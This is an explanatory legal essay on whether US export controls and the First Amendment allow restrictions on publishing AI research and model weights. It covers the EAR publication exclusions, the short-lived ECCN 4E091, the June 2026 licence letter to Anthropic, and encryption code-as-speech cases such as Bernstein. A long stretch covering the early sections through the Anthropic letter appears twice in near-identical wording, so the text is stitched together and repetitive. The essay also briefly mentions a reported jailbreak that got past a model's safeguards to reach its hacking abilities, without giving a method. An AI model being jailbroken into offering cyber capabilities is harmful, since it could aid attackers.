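# Whether US law could restrict publication of AI research and model weights

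## How does US export law treat published AI research and model weights?

US export controls require government permission to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The most important rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The EAR cover information as well as hardware, so they could in principle cover a research result, but they exclude most information that is already public. The First Amendment also limits the government's power to restrict publication.

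An AI laboratory can publish papers, source code and model weights. A paper describes a method or a finding in words and mathematics. Source code is a program in the form that programmers write and read. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the model's architecture (the design of its calculations) they make a working copy of it. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it was most concerned about weights because outsiders can often find a model's architecture and supporting code in public documents, or work them out, but the program produces meaningless output without trained weights. It added that training a new set for an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips and several months or more.

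An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. A closed model's developer keeps the weights private and offers access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers.

### Exports, licences and three First Amendment tests

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, including by email. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export," which BIS treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release occurs when the person inspects something in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or receives it in speech or writing. The deemed-export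 rule does not cover object code, the compiled form that a computer runs and people can hardly read.

A licence is BIS's permission to export an item, and many items under the EAR don't need one. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, in which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item's classification, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it.

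Requiring a licence to publish, unlike requiring one to ship a machine tool, raises a constitutional problem. A prior restraint is a government order or licence requirement that stops speech before publication, and courts presume it unconstitutional. Whether other restrictions survive depends largely on which test a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that it has narrowly tailored the restriction to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass, applies to rules aimed at something other than expression. The government needs an important interest, and the rule may burden speech no more than that interest requires.

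### What counts as "published"

Section 734.7 of the EAR keeps most AI research outside BIS's control. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is not subject to the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include making it available through subscriptions open to any buyer, public libraries, unlimited distribution at a conference that the interested public can attend, and "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public".

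Submitting a paper qualifies too, before any journal has accepted it. An author may send a manuscript, dataset, formula or algorithm to co-authors, editors or reviewers at home or abroad, to researchers doing fundamental research, or to the organisers of an open conference, provided the author intends the material to become public if they accept it. A laboratory that emails a draft to a reviewer in Beijing therefore needs no licence for the draft, and one that posts a preprint or a code repository for all comers has published it. (Encryption code is different, as explained below.)

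The examples of publication in § 734.7(a) do not include model weights, but BIS has treated weights as something a developer can publish. When it wrote a control on weights in January 2025, it exempted any that met the section's definition of "published." Partial releases are harder to classify. A developer that gives weights only to researchers it has vetted has not made them available to the public. If it lets anyone download the weights but forbids redistribution, the release does not clearly meet the requirement that they be available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination," and the section has no special provision for that case.

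A second exclusion, § 734.8, covers technology and software that come out of fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Unlike § 734.7, this exclusion applies before publication, so a university group can discuss unpublished results with a visiting student from abroad.

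Company laboratories have a weaker claim to this second exclusion. It still applies if a sponsor reviews a paper to keep its own secrets out, or briefly delays publication to protect a patent. It stops applying once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep the results restricted or proprietary, as with the weights of a closed model. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers an internal draft that managers may still refuse to release, because the researchers are not yet free to publish it. Once the paper is published, § 734.7 covers it, whether or not the exclusion covered the draft.

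Both exclusions are regulations that BIS wrote and can amend. BIS notes at the start of this part of the EAR that these rules show only how far it has used its legal authority, not the limits of that authority. It can also amend them quickly, because ECRA exempts it from the ordinary duty to propose a rule and take comments first. BIS relied on that exemption when it put its January 2025 rule into effect two days before the rule's formal publication, though it gave exporters until May to comply. Whether BIS could lawfully narrow the exclusion so that the EAR covers weights depends on the Constitution and on limits in other statutes.

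### Two exceptions that could serve as a template

BIS has already made two exceptions to § 734.7. The older one concerns encryption, the subject of the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit in the 1990s. Published encryption software classified under ECCN 5D002 stays under the EAR unless the source code meets separate conditions. Posting a file is generally a way to take it outside the EAR, but § 734.17 treats posting this encryption software where people abroad can download it as an export, unless the person posting it takes precautions against unauthorised transfers.

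Whether export controls apply can also depend on format. A printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, but the same code on a disk is. A printed paper can therefore be exempt from a control that applies to the working file.

The newer exception keeps software or technology for producing certain firearms, or their frames or receivers, under the EAR if someone posts it online in an electronic format that is ready to go into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment. General writing about how guns work does not fit this description. A 2019 copy of § 734.7 on LegalFix, a site that reproduces legal texts, has only the encryption exception, and the amendment history of the present text includes a change in January 2020.

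BIS could adapt that wording to cover model weights. Weights files are also electronic, people also post them online, and they are ready for a machine to use, since the model runs once its weights are loaded into the right software. BIS could provide that the weights of models above some level of capability remain subject to the EAR even after posting, without restricting papers about those models. If the exception named only trained parameters, it probably wouldn't cover source code either.

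The comparison has limits. Both existing exceptions refer to items that already have an ECCN, so a similar exception for weights would need a classification too. A printer file also produces one kind of object, whereas a general-purpose model can do many things, most of them harmless. And the existence of an exception does not show that it would survive a legal challenge. Still, the two exceptions show that BIS has not always treated publication as enough to free a file from export controls.

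### The rise and removal of ECCN 4E091

US export controls for a time included a classification for model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS created ECCN 4E091 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader regulation on chips and models. The entry covered the parameters of models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, counting later fine-tuning but not data collection. BIS used computation as a stand-in for capability and acknowledged that better measures might emerge.

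The Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, with a presumption of denial for most destinations and easier terms for 18 allies and partners. It was concerned that anyone who obtained the weights would have the model's abilities permanently and could more easily remove its safeguards and copy the file without limit. It placed no new restrictions on foreign customers who used a model through an app or an API.

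Published weights were exempt. Modified versions of published models were also exempt if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the computation needed to match the most advanced published model, whichever was higher. BIS also exempted closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the most advanced published model, reasoning that nobody would steal a model weaker than one they could download. Each stronger open release would therefore have reduced the number of closed models subject to controls.

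BIS exempted open weights because it judged that the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence outweighed the risks "for now". It knew of no open-weight model trained above the threshold, and it considered the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also said that open weights helped small companies and independent safety researchers. The government would keep watching, and BIS did not concede that it lacked the power to require a licence. Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, gave a more practical explanation in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026): nobody can contain the global spread of weights after publication.

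The control never came into use. Exporters were to start complying on 15 May 2025, but the law firm Thompson Hine (2025) reported that the Commerce Department announced two days earlier that it was rescinding the rule, and that officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had instructions not to enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS removed it through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mostly about Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. The removal covered ECCN 4E091 and took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

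It is not entirely clear how the EAR now classify closed weights. An item that is subject to the EAR but absent from the Commerce Control List falls into a residual category, EAR99, which carries far fewer licence requirements. With 4E091 gone, closed weights would seem to fall there, but this is an inference from the general rule, and no known BIS ruling applies it to weights. BIS could also list them again. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a temporary "holding" category, 0Y521, in which the agency could place AI models once it had decided which technical features concerned it.

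### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

The government acted against two closed models without waiting for a new classification. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, about its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account, Anthropic would need a licence to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to the models, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for non-compliance. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

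The immediate cause was a reported jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which officials feared would give users access to the model's hacking abilities. Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published in the Miami Herald.

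Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA and section 744.22(b) of the EAR, not on ECCN 4E091. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second allows BIS to inform a particular company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users in certain countries. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department, regarded such letters as routine but the scope of this one as unprecedented.

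The main legal doubt was whether using a model counts as an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains that a deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and that a person who types a prompt into Fable does not see its weights, architecture or code. BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

The government's best answer is that access to a model can slowly become something like possession through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. But BIS leaves object code out of the deemed-export rule even though a patient engineer can recover source code from it. I find no reason in the text to treat distillation more strictly.

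## How does US export law treat published AI research and model weights?

US export controls require people to get the government's permission before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The most important rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The EAR cover information as well as hardware, so in principle they could cover a research result, but they exclude most information that is already public. The First Amendment also limits the government's power to stop people from publishing.

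An AI laboratory can publish papers, source code and model weights. A paper describes a method or finding in words and mathematics. Source code is a program as programmers write and read it. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which together with its architecture (the design of its calculations) make a working copy of the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why the agency was most concerned about weights. Outsiders can often find a model's architecture and supporting code in public documents, or work them out. But the program produces meaningless output without trained weights, and training a new set for an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips and several months or more.

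An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers.

### Exports, licences and three First Amendment tests

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, including by email. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export," which BIS treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release occurs when the person inspects something in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or receives it in speech or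 writing. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the compiled form that a computer runs.

A licence is BIS's permission to export an item, and many items under the EAR do not need one. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Whether an item needs a licence depends on its classification, destination, recipient and intended use.

Requiring a licence to publish raises a constitutional problem that doesn't arise when the government requires one to ship a machine tool. A prior restraint is a government order or licence requirement that stops speech before publication, and courts presume it unconstitutional. Whether other restrictions survive depends largely on which test a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that it has narrowly tailored the restriction to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Intermediate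 scrutiny, which applies to rules aimed at something other than expression, is easier to satisfy. The government needs an important interest, and the rule must not burden speech more than that interest requires.

### What counts as "published"

Section 734.7 of the EAR, titled "Published", keeps most AI research outside BIS's control. According to its text on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the EAR once it has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section's examples include subscriptions open to any buyer, public libraries, unlimited distribution at a conference that the interested public can attend, and "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public".

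Submitting a paper qualifies too, before any journal has accepted it. An author may send a manuscript, dataset, formula or algorithm to co-authors, editors or reviewers at home or abroad, to researchers doing fundamental research, or to the organisers of an open conference, provided the author intends the material to become public if they accept it. A laboratory that emails a draft to a reviewer in Beijing therefore needs no licence for the draft, and one that posts a preprint or a code repository for all comers has published it. (Encryption code is different, as explained below.)

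The examples of publication in § 734.7(a) do not include weights, but BIS has treated weights as publishable. Its January 2025 control on weights exempted any that met the section's definition of "published." Partial releases are harder to classify. If a developer gives weights only to researchers it has vetted, it has not made them available to the public. If it lets anyone download them but forbids redistribution, the release fits poorly with the phrase "without restrictions upon its further dissemination," and the section has no special provision for that case.

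A second exclusion, § 734.8, covers technology and software that come out of fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. This exclusion depends on the researchers' freedom to publish rather than, as in § 734.7, on what has already been done with the material. A university group can therefore discuss unpublished results with a visiting student from abroad.

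Company laboratories have a weaker claim to this protection. A sponsor can review a paper to remove the sponsor's secrets, or delay it briefly to protect a patent, without ending the protection. The protection ends once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep the results restricted or proprietary, as with the weights of a closed model. It is less clear whether an internal draft is protected if managers may still refuse to release it, because the researchers are not yet free to publish. Once the paper is published, § 734.7 covers it, whether or not the draft was protected.

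Both exclusions are regulations that BIS wrote and can amend. BIS notes at the start of this part of the EAR that the part reflects how far it has used its legal authority, not the limits of that authority. BIS can also act quickly, because ECRA exempts it from the ordinary duty to propose a rule and take comments first. It relied on that exemption when it put its January 2025 rule into effect two days before formal publication, though it gave exporters until May to comply. Whether BIS could lawfully narrow the exclusion to control weights depends on the Constitution and on limits in other statutes.

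### Two exceptions that could serve as a template

BIS has already made two exceptions to § 734.7. The older one concerns encryption, the subject of the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit in the 1990s. Published encryption software classified under ECCN 5D002 remains subject to the EAR unless the source code meets separate conditions. A related provision, § 734.17, treats posting such software where people abroad can download it as an export, unless the person posting it takes precautions against unauthorised transfers. Under the general rule, by contrast, posting a file is a way to take it outside the EAR.

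Export controls also depend on format. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not apply the EAR to a printed book of encryption source code, but it does apply them to the same code on a disk. A paper can therefore be exempt from a control that applies to the working file.

The newer exception concerns guns. A 2019 copy of § 734.7 on LegalFix, a site that reproduces legal texts, has only the encryption exception. The current text also has the gun exception, and its amendment history includes a change in January 2020. Under the gun exception, software or technology for producing certain firearms, or their frames or receivers, remains subject to the EAR if someone posts it online in an electronic format ready for use in a 3D printer, computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment. General writing about how guns work does not fit this description.

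BIS could adapt that wording to cover model weights. A weights file is also electronic, posted online, and ready for use by a machine, since the model runs once the file is loaded into the right software. BIS could provide that the weights of models above some level of capability remain subject to the EAR even after posting, without changing how it treats papers about those models. Source code would probably be unaffected too, if the exception named only trained parameters.

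BIS has twice decided that publication should not release a particular kind of file from export controls, which is a precedent for model weights, though an imperfect one. Both existing exceptions refer to items that already have an ECCN, so a similar exception for weights would need a matching classification. A printer file produces one kind of object, whereas a general-purpose model can do many things, most of them harmless. The existence of an exception also doesn't prove that it would survive a legal challenge.

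### The rise and removal of ECCN 4E091

For a time, model weights had their own export classification, ECCN 4E091. BIS created it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader regulation on chips and models. The classification covered the parameters of models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, counting later fine-tuning but not data collection. BIS used computation as a proxy for capability and acknowledged that better measures might emerge.

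The Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, with a presumption of denial for most destinations and easier terms for 18 allies and partners. It worried that anyone who obtained the weights would have the model's abilities permanently, could remove its safeguards more easily, and could copy the file without limit. It placed no new restrictions on foreign customers who used a model through an app or an API.

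BIS exempted published weights. It also exempted modified versions of published models if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the computation needed to match the most advanced published model, whichever was higher. Closed models were exempt if they were trained with less computation than it would take to match the most advanced published model. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a model weaker than one they could download. Each release of a stronger open model would therefore have left fewer closed models under control.

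BIS said it exempted open weights because the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence outweighed the risks "for now". It knew of no open-weight model trained above the threshold, and judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also said that open weights helped small companies and independent safety researchers. The government would continue to monitor the situation, and BIS did not concede that it lacked the power to require a licence. Andrew Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gave the more practical explanation that nobody can contain the global spread of weights after publication.

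The control never came into use. Exporters were to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, and BIS officials were instructed not to enforce it (Thompson Hine, 2025). The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. BIS removed it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mostly about Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), confirms that the removal covered ECCN 4E091 and took effect on 19 November 2026.

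How the EAR now classify closed weights is not entirely clear. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the Commerce Control List falls into a residual category, EAR99, which has far fewer licence requirements. With 4E091 gone, closed weights seem to fall under EAR99, but this is an inference from the general rule, not a BIS ruling on weights. BIS could also list them again. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, points to a temporary "holding" category, 0Y521, where BIS could place a control once it had decided which technical features of AI models concerned it.

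### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

The government acted against two closed models without waiting for a new classification. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, about its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account, Anthropic would need a licence to give access to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

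The immediate cause was a reported jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which officials feared would give users access to the model's hacking abilities. Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published in the Miami Herald.

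Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA and section 744.22(b) of the EAR, not on ECCN 4E091. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second allows BIS to inform a particular company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users in certain countries. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department, considered such letters routine but the breadth of this one unprecedented.

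Lawyers mainly doubted that using a model amounts to an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examines the definitions. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, but a person who prompts Fable doesn't see its weights, architecture, or code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. The government would likely point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies, so that access gradually becomes something like possession. But BIS excludes object code from the deemed-export rule even though a patient engineer can likewise recover source code from it.

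BIS's past practice also conflicted with the letter. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the agency said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access. The pending bill is only weak evidence that BIS lacked that power, since Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power an agency already has. Lutnick had also used a provision about particular countries to restrict every foreigner.

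Four House members asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that ECRA requires before it identifies an emerging technology for control. They also asked whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained unrestricted. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the letter "standardless".

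In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), export lawyer Dilyn Loveless set out the opposing argument that the controls have always covered intangible technology. On this view, if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. This argument explains the urgency better than the legal authority. Rozenshtein had also suggested that a model's individual answers might be controlled technology if they contained information necessary to develop some other controlled item. Users do receive answers, so this theory would avoid the problem of "release". But as the Harvard Law Review replies, Lutnick's letter was about the models and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help to develop.

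All these doubts concern access through a prompt. A company that sent the weights themselves to a foreign national would be in a much worse legal position, because handing over weights probably is a release of technology. The same essay suggests that § 734.7 gave Anthropic "a plausible out". That seems optimistic, because the public could use Fable 5 but nobody outside the company could obtain or redistribute a copy.

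On 23 June, an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, filed a lawsuit in federal court in Washington that might have settled some of these questions. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion makes software for lawyers and is based in San Jose, and that some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and to block enforcement in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it argued that the government had exceeded its authority under both ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute, and cited the latter's protection for "informational materials".

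The government withdrew the order before any ruling. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, on 26 June, in which Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model again, but Fable 5 stayed under the original order. According to Everhem's *The Anatomy of Algorithmic Export Control Revocation*, the whole order ended and both models returned worldwide on 1 July 2026. Legion then dropped its case, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. It therefore remains undecided whether access to a model is an export.

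BIS can send an "is informed" letter only about items subject to the EAR, which include a laboratory's weights until the laboratory posts them publicly. By sending a letter just before an open release, BIS could require a licence for the publication that would otherwise have removed the weights from the EAR's scope. § 734.7 has no provision for this situation.

### The autumn 2026 review framework

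Since June the administration has also been building a less formal system. Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary mechanism for AI companies and the government to work together on the release of advanced models, and by autumn there was a framework for reviewing them. Adam Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. As of 13 October, the administration had not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. It is therefore unclear whether it applies to open-weight releases.

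If the review stays voluntary, it need not affect the existing exclusions. Under BIS's existing rule, § 734.8, research still counts as "intended to be published" if its authors voluntarily submit it to government review before publication, as long as they release it in keeping with that review and any resulting controls.

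## What have courts decided about government limits on code and technical information?

US courts have rarely let the government stop people from publishing written information, even when it was secret, but they have been less consistent about computer code. The Supreme Court has never decided how the First Amendment applies to code, so most of the law comes from the federal courts of appeals, or "circuits". Each circuit covers a region and usually decides cases in panels of three judges. Its published rulings bind the trial courts there, but other circuits can disagree.

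### The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb article

In June 1971 the New York Times and the Washington Post began printing extracts from the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The Nixon administration sued to stop them. In New York Times Co. v. United States, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the government, and the newspapers resumed publication. The Court's unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint. All nine justices also wrote separately, and no detailed test won a majority.

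Later judges, including appeals judge Betty Fletcher in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), have usually turned to Justice Potter Stewart's test, which requires the government to prove that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Justice William Brennan wanted proof that publication would cause harm comparable to endangering a transport ship already at sea.

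In 1979 a trial judge found that an article on how a hydrogen bomb works met Stewart's test. The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print the article, which Howard Morland had written from unclassified sources and interviews. The Atomic Energy Act still allowed the government to seek an injunction against disclosing nuclear weapons data, wherever the writer had found it. The government had no such statute in the Pentagon Papers case.

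In United States v. Progressive, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction blocking publication of an article that contained technical details about building a bomb. He doubted that the article would let just anyone build one, but thought it might help a medium-sized country do so sooner. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He contrasted the article with the Pentagon Papers, which he considered historical.

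The injunction lasted about six months. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information, the government dropped its case, and The Progressive published the article. Because no appeals court ruled on Warren's decision, it is weak precedent, but it is a rare example of an American judge stopping a technical publication on national security grounds.

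### What Freedman requires of a licensing scheme

The government sought an injunction in both of those cases, so it had to persuade a judge before it could block publication for long. Under a licensing scheme, speakers need an official's permission first. Maryland once had such a scheme for films, and a cinema operator named Freedman showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court ruled for him in Freedman v. Maryland (1965).

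Fletcher summarised three safeguards from the case. Officials may delay the speech only for a brief, specified period. A court must be able to review the decision quickly. The censor, not the speaker, must go to court to suppress the speech and carry the burden of proof. Supreme Court justices have since disagreed about whether the third safeguard applies to every licensing scheme.

A related rule, from a 1988 case about newspaper rack permits, forbids giving officials unlimited discretion over who may speak. These requirements apply regardless of how harmful the speech is, so a licensing scheme can be struck down even where the government could have banned the same speech through a carefully written law.

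### Bernstein and the Snuffle program

Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He built it around a one-way hash function, which turns any input into a short output from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The export rules of the time covered encryption but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this absurd, and he designed Snuffle partly to show that a hash function could be used to encrypt. He described the method in a paper with equations and in two programs written in C. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

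In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish. The department administered the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules on military exports. It classified Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed a licence for both the paper and the code. It later said the same about a set of English instructions that restated the code almost word for word. In February 1995 he sued over the licence requirement itself, not over the refusal of a particular application. That June the department said the paper had never needed a licence, but it maintained that the code and the instructions did.

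Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, in the federal trial court in San Francisco, ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that source code is speech, finding "no meaningful difference" between a programming language and German or French (Brockmeier, 2003, *Bernstein wins, sort of*). That December, she held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (Patel, 1996) that ITAR's licensing of encryption was an unlawful prior restraint. By then President Clinton had moved civilian encryption under the Commerce Department's EAR. Bernstein amended his complaint, and in August 1997 Patel held those rules unconstitutional too. The courts put her injunction on hold while the government appealed.

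In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld her decision by two votes to one. Fletcher, writing for the majority, first had to decide whether Bernstein could challenge the licensing scheme as a whole. Bernstein could do so if the scheme gave officials wide power over speech and was closely enough connected with expression. The scheme plainly gave officials wide power, because they could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with US national security and foreign policy interests, and the rules gave no further guidance.

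The harder question was whether source code was expression. Fletcher reasoned that programmers write it for people to read, and that a computer can run only the compiled object code. Cryptographers had told the court that they used source code much as mathematicians use equations, to state a method exactly and let colleagues test it. The government hardly disputed this, but argued that it was regulating what the code could do, not the ideas in it. Fletcher answered that a little functionality could not remove the protection that expression would otherwise have. She pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this would not entitle officials to license speech.

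The scheme failed the first two Freedman safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. The department had to decide internal appeals only "within a reasonable time," and a disappointed applicant could not go to court. These failures were enough to invalidate the scheme, so Fletcher did not decide whether the government also had to start the court case itself. She gave no weight to the rules' limitation to exports, because Bernstein's own right to speak was at stake and the rules counted posting encryption code online as an export.

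The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. Fletcher wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she offered no opinion on object code. She also left open whether strict or intermediate scrutiny would apply to a restriction without these faults. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would cause the kind of immediate danger that Stewart described, so she did not have to consider that question.

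Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics like Bernstein sometimes use source code to convey ideas, but thought most people who obtain encryption code want to encrypt things with it, which made exporting it more like conduct than speech. The rules also covered encryption hardware but not printed articles, which suggested to him that they were aimed at function. He thought Bernstein could still argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own work, but could not have the whole scheme struck down. The majority replied that Bernstein had filed extensive evidence of expressive use and the government had filed none to rebut it. Judge Myron Bright, who cast the second vote for Bernstein, agreed with Nelson that the First Amendment does not protect what code does, and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

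Less than five months after the opinion was issued, Chief Judge Hug of the Ninth Circuit withdrew it on 30 September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the appeal (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). In January 2000 the government loosened the rules, allowing people to post publicly available encryption source code without waiting for a licence, as long as they notified the government. The court cancelled the rehearing that month and returned the case to Patel in April, according to Bernstein's list of filings, *Bernstein v. United States*.

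Bernstein thought the new rules were still too burdensome and filed another complaint in 2002. At a hearing that October, a government lawyer said that regulators did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. Patel relied on such assurances when she dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) quotes her as saying that Bernstein could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement."

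Bernstein therefore did not settle that code is speech, though people often say it did. The withdrawn panel opinion binds no court, even in the Ninth Circuit. Nobody overturned Patel's early rulings, but a trial judge's opinion does not bind other judges, and hers concerned rules that the government has since replaced. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* lists the government as the winner. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a law blog's report, attributes the dismissal to a government strategy of relaxing the rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. Judges can still use the reasoning in the Bernstein opinions if they find it persuasive, and some do.

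### Karn, Junger and Corley

Courts decided three similar disputes between 1996 and 2001. *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (Richey, 1996) and *Junger v. Daley* (Martin, 2000) concerned encryption exports, and the Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program for copying DVDs.

| Case and court | What the law restricted | Did the court treat it as speech? | Test | Who won |
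|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karn: trial court in Washington, Richey | Exporting encryption source code on a disk | Assumed so, without deciding | Intermediate scrutiny | The government, though the case reopened after the rules changed |
| Junger: Sixth Circuit, Martin | Posting encryption source code online without a licence | Yes | Intermediate scrutiny, left for the trial court to apply | Junger won the appeal, but the court did not rule on the regulations |
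| Corley: Second Circuit | Posting a DVD-unlocking program, or knowingly linking to it | Yes, both source and object code | Intermediate scrutiny | The film studios |

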